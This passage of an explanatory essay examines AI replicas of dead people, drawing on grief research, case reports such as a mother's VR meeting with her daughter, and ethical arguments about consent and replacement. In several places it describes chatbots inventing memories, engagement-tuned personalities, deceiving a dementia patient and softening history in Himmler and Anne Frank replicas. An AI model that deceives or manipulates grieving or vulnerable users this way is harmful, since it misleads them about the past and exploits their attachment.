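- difficulty returning to relationships and activities
- emotional numbness
- a feeling that life is meaningless
- intense loneliness

The grief must also cause serious distress or disrupt daily life, clearly exceed the norms of the person's culture or religion, and not be better explained by another disorder. The World Health Organization's definition is less detailed and requires only six months.

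An estimated 9.8% of bereaved people develop the disorder (margin of error 6.8% to 14%), according to *From virtual to real healing*, a review of virtual reality for mourning. The rate is about 49% after accidents, suicides and violent deaths, according to *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*.

A replica could improve some of these symptoms and worsen others. A widow might feel less lonely but find it harder to believe that her husband is dead. Asking her whether the replica comforts her would reveal only the first effect. Comfort is also a poor guide to recovery because grief therapy often makes people sadder for a while, as they face what happened. A pleasant conversation every night could make her evenings easier without bringing her any closer to seeing her friends again.

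Most people's grief also lessens with time, whatever they do, so researchers need a comparison group to tell whether replicas help or harm. Suppose replica users' average score on a grief questionnaire falls from 40 to 30 in six months, while the score of similar mourners without replicas falls from 40 to 26. The users would truthfully report feeling better, even though the replica had slowed their recovery by four points.

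Simply comparing people who use replicas with everyone else could make replicas look harmful even if they had no effect. *From virtual to real healing* points out that a desire to be close to the dead can be a symptom of the disorder, so people with severe grief may be especially likely to seek out a replica.

### Jang Ji-sung and the virtual Nayeon

The best-known meeting with a replica took place on South Korean television. Jang Ji-sung's daughter Nayeon, the third of her four children, died in 2016 at the age of seven. Road to VR's *Mother Meets Recreation of Her Deceased Child in VR* reports that the illness first looked like a cold and that Nayeon died about a month later. Jang was afraid of forgetting her. Mein-MMO's *Mother meets her deceased daughter in virtual reality again* reports that she had Nayeon's name and birthday tattooed on her body, wore a necklace containing some of her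 ashes and visited her grave every month.

The broadcaster MBC spent eight months making a virtual Nayeon. According to *'Meeting You' creator on his controversial show* (Lee, 2020), the producer, Kim Jong-woo, and his team gathered photographs, videos and memories from the family, then made a 3D scan of a child model who resembled Nayeon. They created the replica's voice from child actors' voices and, according to Aju Daily, recorded the model's movements. The replica therefore had Nayeon's looks and favorite clothes but moved like the model. Unlike a deadbot, it followed a script.

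Jang put on a headset and entered a virtual version of a park where Nayeon used to play. The replica ran out from behind a pile of wood and asked Jang where she had been and whether she had been thinking of her. "Always," Jang answered. She tried to touch the girl, but her hands passed through her, according to Reuters' *Mother 'reunites' with deceased daughter in virtual reality* (2020). Later they came to a table with seaweed soup and rice cake, the snack Nayeon had wanted to eat when she recovered.

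Jang used the meeting to say goodbye, which Nayeon's sudden death had prevented. She told the replica that she still had things to do in this world and would join her when they were done. This is close to what the theory of continuing bonds describes, since she kept her relationship with Nayeon while acknowledging that they were now apart.

MBC showed the documentary "Meeting You" on February 6, 2020. Jang afterwards called the meeting a very happy time and said, "I think I've had the dream I've always wanted." Kim told Lee that Jang did not feel manipulated, but some critics called the program emotionally manipulative. A ten-minute clip got 12 million views on YouTube within a week, and Stein found comments ranging from "so sad, yet so heartwarming" to "absolute torture for me".

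Stein objects mainly to the script. The replica said that it hoped its older brother and sister would get along, and Stein calls such lines the producers' guesses. Kim said that he had kept his own ideas out and relied on interviews with the family. Both accounts can be true, because even a producer who relies on the family's memories, such as what the girl liked to eat, has to guess what she would say three years after her death.

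Stein also partly defends the meeting. Many South Koreans value a "good death", in which a person doesn't suffer and has family present, and the meeting may have given Jang the impression of one. This interpretation is plausible, but it is Stein's rather than Jang's.

Her gratitude is good evidence that the meeting comforted her, but weak evidence about her grief in the long run. The producers had chosen her, and she spoke about the meeting within weeks of the broadcast. She seems to have made no later public statement about the meeting's effects. She had one short meeting with a fixed ending, so we can learn little from her experience about chatbots that people can use every night.

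### Forty minutes of chat

The study by Manning and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder is more systematic. They recruited 16 people aged 22 to 50 through social media and personal contacts, all of whom had said they were willing to talk to an AI based on someone they had lost. Ten had lost a grandparent. The others had lost a father, a mother, a stepfather, a brother, a friend and a family friend. For 13 participants, the death had occurred at least two years earlier. None had lost a partner or a child, which often causes the most severe grief.

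Each participant chatted for about 20 minutes with a replica that spoke as the dead person and for about as long with one that spoke about them, in random order. At 60 to 90 seconds per reply, a conversation could contain no more than about 20 replies:

20 minutes × 60 seconds ÷ 60 = 20 replies

20 minutes × 60 seconds ÷ 90 = 13 replies

Even so, some participants found the experience powerful. A 32-year-old woman said she was "getting the closure I needed so bad". (The paper lists her as having lost a grandmother but elsewhere mentions a mother and a sister.) A 50-year-old woman, whose grandmother had once promised to visit her after death, thanked the replica for keeping the promise and asked it to come again.

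Most participants preferred the replica that spoke as the dead person. CU Boulder's own account, *If you could chat with an AI ghost*, describes this preference as universal, but the paper includes exceptions. A 22-year-old who had lost her mother preferred the third-person version because the other was "almost too real". Another woman found the third-person version more like her grandmother because it delivered monologues. Her grandmother had also talked at her, which she did not miss.

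Manning and colleagues' main finding is that emotional fit mattered more to participants than factual accuracy. One man's replica got his stepfather's background right but greeted him in a way his stepfather never would have, using the word "champ", according to CU Boulder. He could not get back into the conversation. The 50-year-old woman noticed Spanish endearments that her grandmother would not have used, but overlooked them. The woman who spoke of closure wanted shorter messages and emojis because the long replies read like emails.

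The setup may have exaggerated this finding. The model had only a brief description of each person, so it had few facts to get right or wrong. Participants also often asked about things they had forgotten or never known, so they could not recognize a wrong answer. People may care more about accuracy when they can check it.

All the participants told the researchers they would use such a replica again, according to CU Boulder. But they had volunteered to try one, and they answered just after a moving conversation, during which a researcher was available to help and an operator screened every reply. Manning and colleagues did not measure anyone's grief before or after the conversation. Their study is evidence that a short, supervised conversation can comfort willing adults, most of them years past their loss.

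### Comfort, farewell and unfinished business

Other interview studies also found that people valued these conversations. Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues (2023, cited in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, 2026) interviewed ten mourners who had used chatbots at various stages of grief. Some had the chatbot simulate the dead person, while others used it as a friend or a listener. Li and Lan (2026) found that users valued a private space to grieve. Both samples probably missed many people who had tried a chatbot and hated it.

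Mourners often have what therapists call unfinished business, such as an apology they never made or a quarrel they never settled. A replica lets them say what they left unsaid. But the relief may come from saying it rather than from the reply, in which case a letter to the dead person might work as well. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing the two.

Unlike a letter, a replica can keep answering questions, and for some questions this could make matters worse. One Colorado participant worried about her brother, who was still asking "How could she do this to me?" months after a death. She feared that he would become addicted to questioning a replica, because "no answer would ever be enough".

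People can also feel that a dead person is present without any technology. Adelaide University's *Breakthrough study reveals promising therapy for prolonged grief* reports that between 30% and 80% of people have had experiences such as hearing a dead person's voice or feeling their touch. The university's researchers tested a therapy in which such experiences sometimes occur. According to the trial's entry in the ISRCTN registry, participants had two 90-minute sessions in which they recalled sad memories while making eye movements or feeling taps. Those who sensed the dead person during therapy reported a stronger sense of that person's continuing presence a month later. But they were not randomly assigned to have this experience, so they may already have differed from the other participants.

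Even the effect of genuine recordings is uncertain. *The Sound of Grief* found no scientific studies of mourners who listen to old voicemails. It found only online posts, in which some people described listening as comforting and others as too painful.

### Avoidance, dependence and a second loss

Avoiding reminders of a death is a symptom of prolonged grief disorder, and a replica could make this avoidance easier. A man who asks his dead wife's replica about its day can pretend for a while that she is alive. But people can also use a replica while acknowledging the death. One Colorado participant asked his grandfather's replica, "What would you tell me if you were here?" No study seems to have measured whether replica users become more or less accepting of a death. Francesco Fanti Rovetta, who studies virtual reality and grief, and his colleagues warn in Nautilus that someone in profound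 grief could become attached to a realistic avatar and develop the delusion that the dead person is still alive. There appears to be no documented case of this.

The fear that bereaved people will become dependent on replicas is much more common than evidence that they do. Li and Lan's paper raises dependence as a concern, and some of their participants had used a deadbot for two years, but frequent or long use alone doesn't show dependence. A woman who talks to her father's replica every Sunday for ten years might be no more dependent than if she visited his grave every Sunday. She would be dependent if she wanted to stop and couldn't, or if the conversations replaced friends and work.

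Most of the other evidence consists of people's expectations. A man in the Colorado study doubted that he would like who he would become if he kept using the replica. Participants more often feared for other people. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* reports similar worries among 25 people in Guangdong province, 23 of them bereaved. *Possible Health Benefits and Risks of DeepFake Videos* reports them among nursing students. These interviews show that the fear is widespread but not that it is justified, because the studies did not require interviewees to have used a replica.

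One of the clearest reports of harm involves distress while using a replica, rather than avoidance or dependence. Rebecca Nolan, a Canadian, lost her father when she was 14. Fifteen years later, she used recordings he had made to build a talking replica for a radio documentary. CTV News' *AI ghosts are a tool of our age* reports that she trained it for three months and talked to it for about two hours. She found it beautiful at first, but after an hour and a half it became distressing, and she decided that it was hurting her more than helping. She asked whether any part of her father was in there, and the replica answered that it was only an echo. She has not used it since.

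Nolan used to talk to her father in her head, telling him about her life and imagining his replies. Since building the replica, she has felt as if he were in a computer instead of inside her, and she misses the relationship they had. If her account is right, the replica damaged a continuing bond that she had kept up for years without it. Her case also qualifies the Colorado finding about accuracy. When the replica described a camping trip that had never happened, she got angry and told it to stick to the recordings.

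She is one person, and she made her replica for a broadcast, which may have affected how she used it and how she tells the story. But her account suggests asking other users whether they still talk to the dead person in their own minds, which researchers could easily do.

Users could suffer a second loss if a company closes, changes the replica or raises the price beyond what they can pay. Several of the Guangdong interviewees worried that feeling the dead person's presence again would make a later separation more painful. No study appears to have followed mourners who lost a replica of a real person, so the nearest evidence is the grief-like reaction that Replika users reported when their fictional partners lost features.

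How the contact ends probably matters. Jang's meeting also ended, but she described it as happy, perhaps because she had gone to say goodbye. Someone who opens an app and finds that the company has shut down doesn't get that chance.

### How many people want a replica?

Most people say they don't want a digital replica of a loved one. In a survey by Willful, a Canadian company that helps people write wills, 75% of respondents would not want their partner's memories and personality turned into a chatbot. *Would you talk to an AI version of a loved one*, published by Now Toronto, puts the figure at 76% for Ontario, where 6% would want to keep chatting with a digital version of a loved one.

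Young people may be more interested in creating a digital version of a loved one. Among people aged 18 to 24, 24% were interested, according to Premier Christian News' *New report warns Christians against falling into the trap of griefbots*. Mladin (2024) examined the subject in *AI and the Afterlife* for the British religious think tank Theos.

The company Empathy surveyed more than 6,000 bereaved adults in Canada, the United States and Britain. It found that 56% were comfortable with AI handling practical tasks such as paperwork, but only 23% with AI recreating a loved one's voice. The company also reports that 97% of those who had used AI while grieving found it helpful. That figure covers every use of AI, including help with forms, so it is not evidence that replicas help.

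These surveys asked different questions, and companies with products to sell ran two of them. Opinions may also change after a death. Li and Lan's participants easily made deadbots from ordinary chatbots, and experts told CTV News that many people who use replicas may not admit it.

### One session with a therapist or a subscription

Long before digital replicas existed, therapists used the empty-chair technique, in which a patient speaks to a chair as if the dead person were sitting in it. Many people with prolonged grief disorder find this difficult because they avoid memories of the person. Rovetta and colleagues propose that virtual reality could help by requiring less imagination, but only under clinical supervision.

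Another option is a deepfake on a screen. *Promising for patients or deeply disturbing?*, a paper on the ethics of such therapy, explains that one person's facial expressions can control another person's face in live video. A human could therefore decide what the dead person appears to say and stop if the patient became too upset, safeguards that an unsupervised language model lacks.

Petkovski and colleagues (2026) plan to add a deepfake to imagery rescripting, a treatment in which patients return in imagination to a painful memory and change how it goes. A daughter who missed her father's death might imagine arriving in time to speak to him. The researchers hope the deepfake will make the scene more emotionally engaging. They have designed what they call the first study of this approach for prolonged grief disorder, and the abstract of their plan appears in Behaviorist Book Club's *Virtual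 rescripting after loss using deepfake technology in prolonged grief treatment*.

Nine patients will each have three sessions with a therapist over five weeks. The first introduces the treatment, the second is when the patient meets the deepfake, and the third evaluates it. The researchers will randomly assign each patient to wait five, six or seven weeks before starting, rather than use a separate control group, and everyone will fill in weekly questionnaires throughout. If patients improve soon after they start, however long they waited, the treatment is a more likely cause than time alone.

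There are no results yet, and even good ones would leave much uncertain. A study of nine people could easily miss a serious harm. If the treatment made 28% of patients worse, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the nine got worse:

0.72⁹ = 0.05

The abstract also mentions no measurements after the five weeks of treatment, so the study may not detect a relapse months later.

Therapists have already used virtual reality to treat grief without a replica. *Multi-modal motion-assisted memory desensitization and reconsolidation for traumatic grief* describes ten weekly sessions, eight of them on a treadmill in front of a large curved screen. After warming up to music that recalls the dead person, the patient walks toward pictures connected with the loss while a therapist asks questions and gives guidance. The one patient in the report improved, but we can't tell from a single case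 how much the technology contributed.

Conventional grief treatments have far better evidence than replicas of the dead, which appear never to have been tested in a randomized trial. HealthDay's *Psychotherapy can improve grief disorder for bereaved persons* (2026) covers a review of 169 randomized trials, which found that individual therapy can reduce grief and depression, though many of the trials had a substantial risk of bias. HealthDay's *Integrative CBT for Prolonged Grief Beats Present-Centered Therapy* (2024) describes one of the stronger trials, which compared cognitive behavioral therapy designed for prolonged grief with a therapy focused on patients' present problems. Both groups had 106 people and a therapist's attention, but the grief therapy reduced symptoms more by the end of treatment.

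The planned deepfake treatment also differs greatly from the way most people now use replicas:

| | Planned treatment | Typical deadbot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Adults with prolonged grief disorder | Anyone who wants one |
| Contact with the replica | One session | As often as the user likes |
| Supervision | A therapist | Usually none |
| Ending | Fixed in advance | When the user quits or the company withdraws it |
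| Record of effects | Weekly questionnaires | Usually none |

If the treatment works, companies may cite it in their advertising. But its success would be evidence only for a single guided meeting, not for a subscription, because a replica that helps someone say goodbye once could still harm them if they used it every night.

The lack of supervision also makes harm harder to detect. In *Internet-Delivered Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy (iCBT) for Spanish-Speaking Adults with Prolonged Grief Disorder (PGD)*, 31 people received the same treatment either through an online program or from a therapist by video. Eight of the 16 in the online group dropped out, compared with five of the 15 in the video group. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the researchers knew how many people had left. A company that surveys only its current subscribers will not hear from anyone who quit because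 the replica upset them.

*Governing Patient-Facing AI-Generated Video in Digital Health* rates the risk of a therapist-led goodbye with a deepfake as moderate to high, even with careful preparation. It would allow such sessions only in research or specialist clinics that screen patients, follow them up and stop at once if someone reacts badly. These ratings are expert judgments, since there is no outcome data to base them on. But if one supervised session needs such precautions, months of private use probably need some too.

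### Children

Almost all this evidence concerns adults. Manning and colleagues accepted nobody under 18, and Li and Lan's youngest participant was 17. Nayeon's three siblings watched on a monitor as their mother, Jang, met the replica, but Kim's published comments about the meeting's effect are about Jang.

Young children often don't understand that death is permanent, and a replica that answers their questions could make this harder to learn. Clinicians can diagnose prolonged grief disorder in children six months after a death, compared with 12 months for adults.

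One of the Guangdong interviewees, a nurse, thought that a replica could help the emotional development of a child who barely remembers a dead parent. Such a child might well want a replica, but would have few memories to check it against and so would struggle to notice made-up details.

The paper on the Guangdong interviews cites the suicide of a 14-year-old American boy in February 2024, after he used a chatbot, as a warning about griefbots. The chatbot played a fictional character, not someone who had died, so the case is a serious reason for concern about teenagers and companion chatbots but provides no direct evidence about replicas of the dead.

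Jack Manning, who led the Colorado study, lost his sister when they were both children. He came to think that replicas can give adults some closure and peace. But he calls the idea of himself at 11, alone late at night with a chatbot that answers as his sister, "a very scary thought".

Researchers could in principle test replicas with children, since the review of 169 trials included treatments for bereaved children. Such a trial would be hard to justify before there are good results from adults. In the meantime, a dying parent who wants to leave something for a child can record stories and messages. The child can play or ignore them, and they will contain only what the parent said.

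## When is it wrong to make or use a replica?

A replica could comfort everyone who uses it and still be wrong to make. Suppose a man tells his wife that he doesn't want anyone to imitate him after his death, and she makes a replica of him anyway. It comforts her, costs little and never invents anything important. Many people would feel that she had betrayed him, even though he will never know.

Philosophers disagree about how much his wishes should count against her needs, and about whether her comfort would be worth having if it rested on something false.

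### Can anyone wrong the dead?

Someone who thinks that only experiences can be good or bad for a person will conclude that the wife has not harmed her husband, because he is dead and can't feel anything. On this view, the only harm she may have done is to make other people worry that their own families will ignore their wishes.

Most people don't live by this view. They carry out wills, keep deathbed promises and object when someone slanders a dead friend. One explanation is that people care about more than their own experiences. A man may want his wife to be faithful, not just want to believe that she is. He can also want nobody to imitate him after he dies, and his death doesn't cancel that wish.

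The philosopher Regina Fabry told Medical Xpress (2024) that some people do not want to be "zombified" as a chatbot, while others might ask for one and collect data for it. She thinks the bereaved and the companies are morally obliged to respect the wishes of the dead in both cases. The obligation has limits, since few people think a dead husband can forbid his widow to remarry. He has a better claim to refuse a replica, because it uses his voice and speaks in his name, whereas remarriage is about her life.

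Öhman and Floridi's *An Ethical Framework for the Digital Afterlife Industry* would also protect people who left no instructions. They regard the data a person leaves as an "informational corpse", part of the person and not just property. They divide the industry into firms that manage a dead person's accounts, firms that send messages after a death, online memorials, and "re-creation services" that generate new content.

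Museums have rules for displaying human remains that have no clear owner. The International Council of Museums' code requires respect for human dignity, which doesn't depend on the person being aware of anything. Öhman and Floridi conclude that firms must not use digital remains solely for profit, even if they legally own the data and the relatives consent. They worry that the most successful chatbot will be the version of a person that customers like best. *The Ethics of ‘Deathbots’* (Lindemann, 2022) illustrates this with a company that makes an introvert's replica more outgoing so that users keep talking.

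Öhman and Floridi propose three minimum requirements for these firms:

1. Tell customers how their data may appear after their death.
2. Do not depict them in a radically different way from the bot they signed up for.
3. Let people upload only their own data, so that nobody makes a bot of a dead relative or friend.

The third requirement would prohibit most deadbots, but it is unclear what counts as someone's own data. A grandmother's private emails are hers, but her grandson has the letters she sent him, and his memories of her are surely his. The replicas in Manning and colleagues' study needed only a survivor's description, so they might meet the requirement even though they spoke as the dead person.

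The comparison with museums also fits strangers better than families. The museum code is meant to keep human remains from the "morbidly curious", a description that hardly fits a grieving granddaughter. It seems reasonable to forbid a company to turn a dead customer's account into a product, but forbidding a family to use its own letters and memories in private needs a separate argument.

### Does permission cover sentences that nobody said?

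A woman who records stories for her grandchildren knows what they will hear, but if she agrees to a generative replica, she cannot know what it will say. In *Digital Dybbuks and virtual Golems*, Kozlovski and Makhortykh doubt whether anyone can give informed consent to such unpredictable output. They ask whether a digital duplicate, like slavery, is something to which nobody can truly consent.

That comparison seems too strong. People often authorize someone to act for them without knowing exactly what that person will do, for example when they grant a power of attorney. They accept a range of outcomes and choose someone to stay within it. A person could likewise agree to a replica for certain relatives, on certain subjects and for a limited time, and name someone who can shut it down.

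Even careful permission doesn't cover every use of a replica. In *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots*, Atay Kozlovski, Edina Harbinja and Roel Dobbe describe a hypothetical woman, Anne Clark, who dies in 2040 after spending her last years giving journals, recordings and interviews to a project that will create a replica for her family. The replica begins with text and later gains a synthetic voice and a video avatar. Her family could also let it join group chats, where it might argue with her cousins. Anne clearly agreed to a replica, but she may never have imagined it being used this way.

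Kozlovski, Harbinja and Dobbe also describe a problem that more data would not solve. People's values often support several options without settling which is best. Suppose Anne's granddaughter asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near her sick father. Anne might reasonably have recommended either, and her choice would have been partly a decision about what kind of person to be. A replica that recommends the job makes a choice that Anne never made. If the system learns from its own answers, it may gradually become less like her.

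Anne's permission therefore doesn't mean she endorses everything the replica says. Permission also doesn't make every use of a replica right. Buben (2025) points out in *Digital Replacement of the Dead* that if someone gives him permission to punch them in the face, he might still be blameworthy for doing it.

If the dead person gave no permission, somebody else has to decide whether to make a replica. In sciencenews.dk's *Digital doppelgängers may extend lifespan*, Sebastian Porsdam Mann, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, says people should always get consent before making a personalized language model. Requiring consent protects people who would have refused, but it also rules out replicas of people who died without warning and would have agreed.

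The next of kin are the obvious people to ask, but they may want the replica themselves. Some scholars prefer to speak of stewards, who have duties toward the dead person, instead of owners. Kozlovski, Harbinja and Dobbe note that it is unresolved whether the steward should be a relative, an estate or a public archive. The steward should ask what the dead person would have accepted, which may differ from what the survivors want. If the person kept a diary locked, that is some evidence that they would not have wanted it used for a replica.

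The need for permission probably fades with time. As Kozlovski and Makhortykh remark, it would be almost comical to require Julius Caesar's consent.

### Can a grieving person agree freely?

Lindemann thinks the debate has paid too much attention to the dignity of the dead and too little to the autonomy of the bereaved. She discusses Stella, an imaginary woman who talks every night to a replica of her grandmother Jean. She says that in ordinary grief, the bond with a dead person gradually becomes an inner sense of their presence, which nobody can take away. But part of Stella's bond remains in a product, and if losing the product would mean losing Jean again, Stella is in a poor position to refuse whatever the company asks.

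On this account, Stella may have signed up freely but become less free with each renewal. *Chatting with the Dead* (Blog of the APA, 2024) calls this the "autonomy problem". Lindemann admits there was no empirical evidence on how such bots affect grief, and the evidence since then is limited. One of the few relevant studies offers evidence against the autonomy problem. According to Undark (2024), most of the ten mourners Xygkou and colleagues interviewed talked to their chatbots for less than a year, and they knew they were talking to a chatbot.

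Grieving people can still make decisions. When a relative dies, they arrange the funeral and sometimes consent to organ donation, and it would be insulting to treat these decisions as void. But a decision made in acute grief is a less reliable guide to what they will want later, which is a reason to let them reverse it easily and to ask them again after a few months.

A user can also consent to talking with a replica without consenting to its effects on her memory. A patient who agrees to an operation accepts only the risks that the surgeon has explained. Similarly, a user may know that her father's replica is software, but unless somebody has warned her, she has not accepted the risk of later mistaking its stories for ones her father told. An honest warning would have to include the fact that nobody knows how often this happens.

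Even a user who accepts the risk of false memories may be unable to tell when she has one. A patient whose hand goes numb after an operation can complain, but someone with a convincing false memory notices nothing wrong, so her right to stop using the replica does little to protect her. She may also pass the false story on to her children, who never agreed to the risk.

### Comforting lies in dementia care

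A person with dementia may not know that a visitor is a replica, however clearly someone explains it. Families and carers argued about a similar problem long before replicas existed. A woman with Alzheimer's disease asks every afternoon when her husband will be home, although he died nine years ago. If her daughter tells her the truth, the mother may grieve as though hearing it for the first time, and ask again an hour later. If the daughter says he is at work, her mother calms down.

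Defenders of such lies argue that the truth normally helps people understand their situation and act on it, but this woman cannot retain it, so it only causes her pain. Opponents reply that carers may lie for their own convenience, and that a patient who notices the lie in a lucid moment may stop trusting the people she depends on. A common compromise is to respond to her feelings first, perhaps by saying that she must miss him and asking how they met, and to lie only if nothing else relieves her distress.

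Some care homes also play recordings of relatives. In simulated presence therapy, a family member records one side of a telephone conversation, leaving pauses for the patient to answer. There is little good evidence on how well it works.

A replica of the husband would be a more elaborate lie than "He's at work". The daughter can watch her mother's face and change the subject, but a chatbot might tell her mother that he will be home by six and leave her waiting at the door. Seeing and hearing the replica could also make the lie harder for the woman to doubt in a lucid moment. An understaffed care home might be tempted to leave her with the screen instead of a person.

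The replica might also do things a carer cannot. If she refuses food from strangers, her husband's voice might persuade her to eat, but it could also persuade her to sign a document. Her family would need to control what the replica asks her to do, because she can no longer protect herself.

Deceiving a woman with dementia is easier to excuse than the deception in the Shandong case, because someone who would forget her son's death within the hour loses much less when it is hidden from her. Buben cites another Chinese family, in which a man named Yang wanted an avatar of his dead uncle to make video calls to his ailing grandmother. Neither report suggests that these women were unable to understand that their sons had died. By hiding the deaths, their families took away their chance to mourn.

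The best guide to the wishes of a widow with dementia is what she said while she could still understand the question. Early in the disease, her daughter could ask, "If you forget that Dad has died, would you want us to let you talk to him?" If she never answered, playing a real recording of him seems safer than using a replica. It may comfort her without leading her to think he is on his way.

### Does a replica treat the dead as replaceable?

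Buben distinguishes two ways of preserving something of the dead: recollection, which keeps people aware of what they have lost, and replacement, which covers the loss by finding something else to fill the dead person's role. Letters and photographs mostly support recollection, but replicas make replacement more tempting because they interact with the user. Buben compares replacement with remarrying very soon after a spouse's death, which many people find distasteful because it seems to undervalue the person who died.

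The philosopher Patrick Stokes gives two reasons why replacement would be wrong. The first, from Immanuel Kant, is that people should not treat others merely as a means to their own ends. The second is that if software can take over a wife's role, her husband seems to have loved whatever filled the role and not her in particular. Stokes compares a memorial profile to a stuffed pet, and an avatar to a new pet of the same breed given the old one's name.

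Lindemann once objected that no replica could make her forget her mother had died. Buben answers that nobody has to forget. A man can know that his wife is dead and still use her replica to avoid missing her.

Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler object more convincingly that users know the relationship is one-sided, because the replica has no life of its own to share. Users therefore treat the conversation as make-believe, much as people do when they talk to a photograph. Krueger and Osler agree that replacement would be bad, partly because people can grow by learning to live without someone, but they don't consider the danger urgent.

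Buben replies that better technology will make the one-sidedness harder to notice, and that people may start using a replica to replace the dead person without meaning to. He adds that some of the uses Krueger and Osler describe approvingly, such as asking a partner's replica how to react to an unkind colleague, already give the dead person's role to software.

Buben's examples vary in strength. The entrepreneur Justin Harrison wants to eradicate grief. He has a replica of his mother and hopes for a robot version that could pick up his children, and he isn't sure that an advanced enough replica would differ meaningfully from her. The artist Laurie Anderson uses a chatbot based on her late husband, the musician Lou Reed, to keep writing in his style. She says she doesn't think she is talking to him and that three-quarters of what it produces is "idiotic and stupid". Buben nevertheless considers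 her use of the chatbot an unambiguous case of using the dead as an instrument.

Kant objected to treating people *merely* as means. Harrison seems to fit that worry, but Anderson does not. A son who cooks from his late mother's recipes is using something of hers to make dinner, but that doesn't mean he valued her only as a cook. Anderson could collaborate with any songwriting software, and she presumably chose an imitation of Reed because he is not interchangeable with anyone else.

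The argument is more convincing when the user never loved the dead person. Buben imagines a university that makes a replica of a popular professor without her consent and keeps "her" on the timetable to save money. The university has no grief to work through, and the replica lets it avoid hiring a successor or acknowledging that she is gone.

Buben concludes that replacement already deserves serious concern, though he allows that his examples do not show how common it is. He also accepts that a recently bereaved person's acute need could outweigh the reasons against it for a while. Blog of the APA adds that replacing the lost relationship could lead to self-deception and affect how the bereaved relate to the living. Studies of users could test whether this happens.

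### What is lost if a false memory comforts?

S17 wanted to know whether the story about the scarf was true, though she might have been happier if she had simply believed it. The story was tender, and her grandmother probably would not have minded.

If wellbeing depends only on how life feels, a comforting false memory makes someone better off unless it causes trouble later. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick challenged this view by imagining a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about what really happens. But when the philosopher Felipe De Brigard later asked people to imagine that they were already in the machine, about half of those told nothing about their real lives chose to stay. These choices may partly reflect attachment to the life people already know. Someone who has treasured a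 false memory for years might want to keep it for the same reason.

True memories are also useful. A woman who remembers her father's rages may recognize the same pattern in a new partner. If a replica has led her to remember him as patient, she loses that warning. The scarf story would probably never mislead S17 about anything important, so it matters less whether the story is true.

Something is also lost if a granddaughter's affection comes to depend on invented stories, because it is then less and less about her real grandmother. The loss hardly matters if the stories invent a single afternoon, but it does if they invent a whole personality. Being faithful to the dead doesn't require remembering everything about them, though. A family can leave a grandfather's drinking out of his eulogy and still know that he drank.

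People also use their memories to explain who they are. When software supplies an episode from someone's childhood, it changes that explanation without their consent. This objection is weaker if they choose the change, as S8 did with her father's sternness. But once she has forgotten that he was stern, she can no longer reconsider. She may also have a brother who suffered more from their father's temper and needs her to remember it.

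The choice is harder when the person grieving had a harsh parent. Live Science's *AI griefbots could change how we mourn* describes Roro, a Chinese woman in her mid-20s who lost her mother to cancer. When Roro was a child, her mother had often followed care with criticism, and after the death Roro could not reconcile herself to their past. Suppose someone like her made a replica that apologized. The apology might help her, much as acting out the scene with a therapist might, as long as she knew that her mother had never said it. If she later remembered it as real, she would credit her mother with remorse her mother may never have felt, and she might even decide that she had exaggerated how harsh her childhood was.

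Making a traumatic memory less painful is different from changing what the patient believes happened. An assault survivor who imagines a new ending during imagery rescripting knows that she invented it. She loses nothing she needs if the memory becomes less frightening, but if she stops believing that the assault happened, she may be unable to testify or warn others, and she won't understand why certain places still frighten her.

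There are exceptions. A dying man who has been tormented by a memory for 50 years has little time left in which he would need it to guide him. If nobody else depends on his account, it might be kinder to leave him with a false but peaceful version, provided he wanted it.

Softening the past is hardest to defend when the public relies on the memory of it. Kozlovski and Makhortykh describe a replica of the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler that expressed regret and claimed his actions had gone further than he intended. A replica of Anne Frank, made for schools, avoided blaming the Nazis for her death and suggested learning from the past instead. A pupil may know too little about Himmler to notice what the replica changes, unlike a daughter who can compare a gentle replica with the father she knew.

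### Five conditions and one survivor

In 2024 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed a "Minimally Viable Permissibility Principle" for replicas of real people, living or dead. It has five conditions:

- **Authentic presence:** the situation doesn't require the real person.
- **Consent:** the person copied has given informed consent to the replica and its continuing use.
- **Positive value:** the replica does at least some good.
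- **Transparency:** people who deal with the replica know what it is.
- **Mitigation of harm:** someone has taken appropriate steps to reduce the risks.

A replica that meets all five is permissible. One that fails a condition is not necessarily wrong, but its makers need some other justification.

Kozlovski and Makhortykh apply the principle to replicas of Holocaust survivors, with Eva Kor as their main example. Kor and her sister Miriam survived Josef Mengele's experiments at Auschwitz. In 1995 she stood by the ruins of the gas chambers and read a statement in her own name forgiving all Nazis, which other survivors still find controversial. She gave an interview in 2016 for a system that answers visitors' questions with recorded clips, and died in 2019. Kozlovski and Makhortykh ask what would change if such a system could generate new answers.

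**Authentic presence.** Only a witness can give testimony, so a generative replica of Kor could at best simulate it. But visitors can no longer meet her, so the replica would not replace a real meeting. The condition is probably met if the museum doesn't present the replica's new answers as testimony.

**Consent.** Kor's recorded interview does not show that she would have agreed to have new sentences generated in her voice. Kozlovski and Makhortykh ask whether an archive or a survivor's descendants could consent instead, and leave the question open. Without clearer evidence of her wishes, the generative version does not meet the consent requirement.

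**Positive value.** The replica could answer questions that nobody asked her in 2016, which easily meets the minimum. Kozlovski and Makhortykh think this minimum is too low for such a sensitive subject and would require the benefits to outweigh the risks.

**Transparency.** Museum visitors would know that they were talking to a replica, but they would also need to know which answers came from Kor. Kozlovski and Makhortykh suggest that the replica say "I" when it quotes her and add a disclaimer when it goes beyond her testimony. This would require a system that keeps her recorded words separate from generated text.

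**Mitigation of harm.** The replica could make Kor sound angrier than she was, or reduce her to a caricature of forgiveness. It might also apply her views to the Rwandan genocide, although her forgiveness of the people who harmed her does not show what she would have said about other victims. The museum could block such topics, check the answers regularly and have a guide discuss them with visitors. These measures would reduce the risk, but they could make the conversation less immersive, and immersion was the reason for building the replica.

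The recorded version of Kor does much better on consent and transparency, because she gave every answer herself. The principle is hard to meet in private use, as S17's chatbot shows. There is no sign that S17's grandmother agreed to it, and although S17 knew she was using software, she could not tell which of its stories were made up.

Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*, propose a more flexible approach. They would judge each use by whether its harms are proportionate to its purpose. Permission, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access would still matter, but their weight would vary between, for example, medicine and entertainment. A chatbot might then be acceptable in private but not in a museum. This flexibility also makes it easier for people to justify what they already wanted to do.

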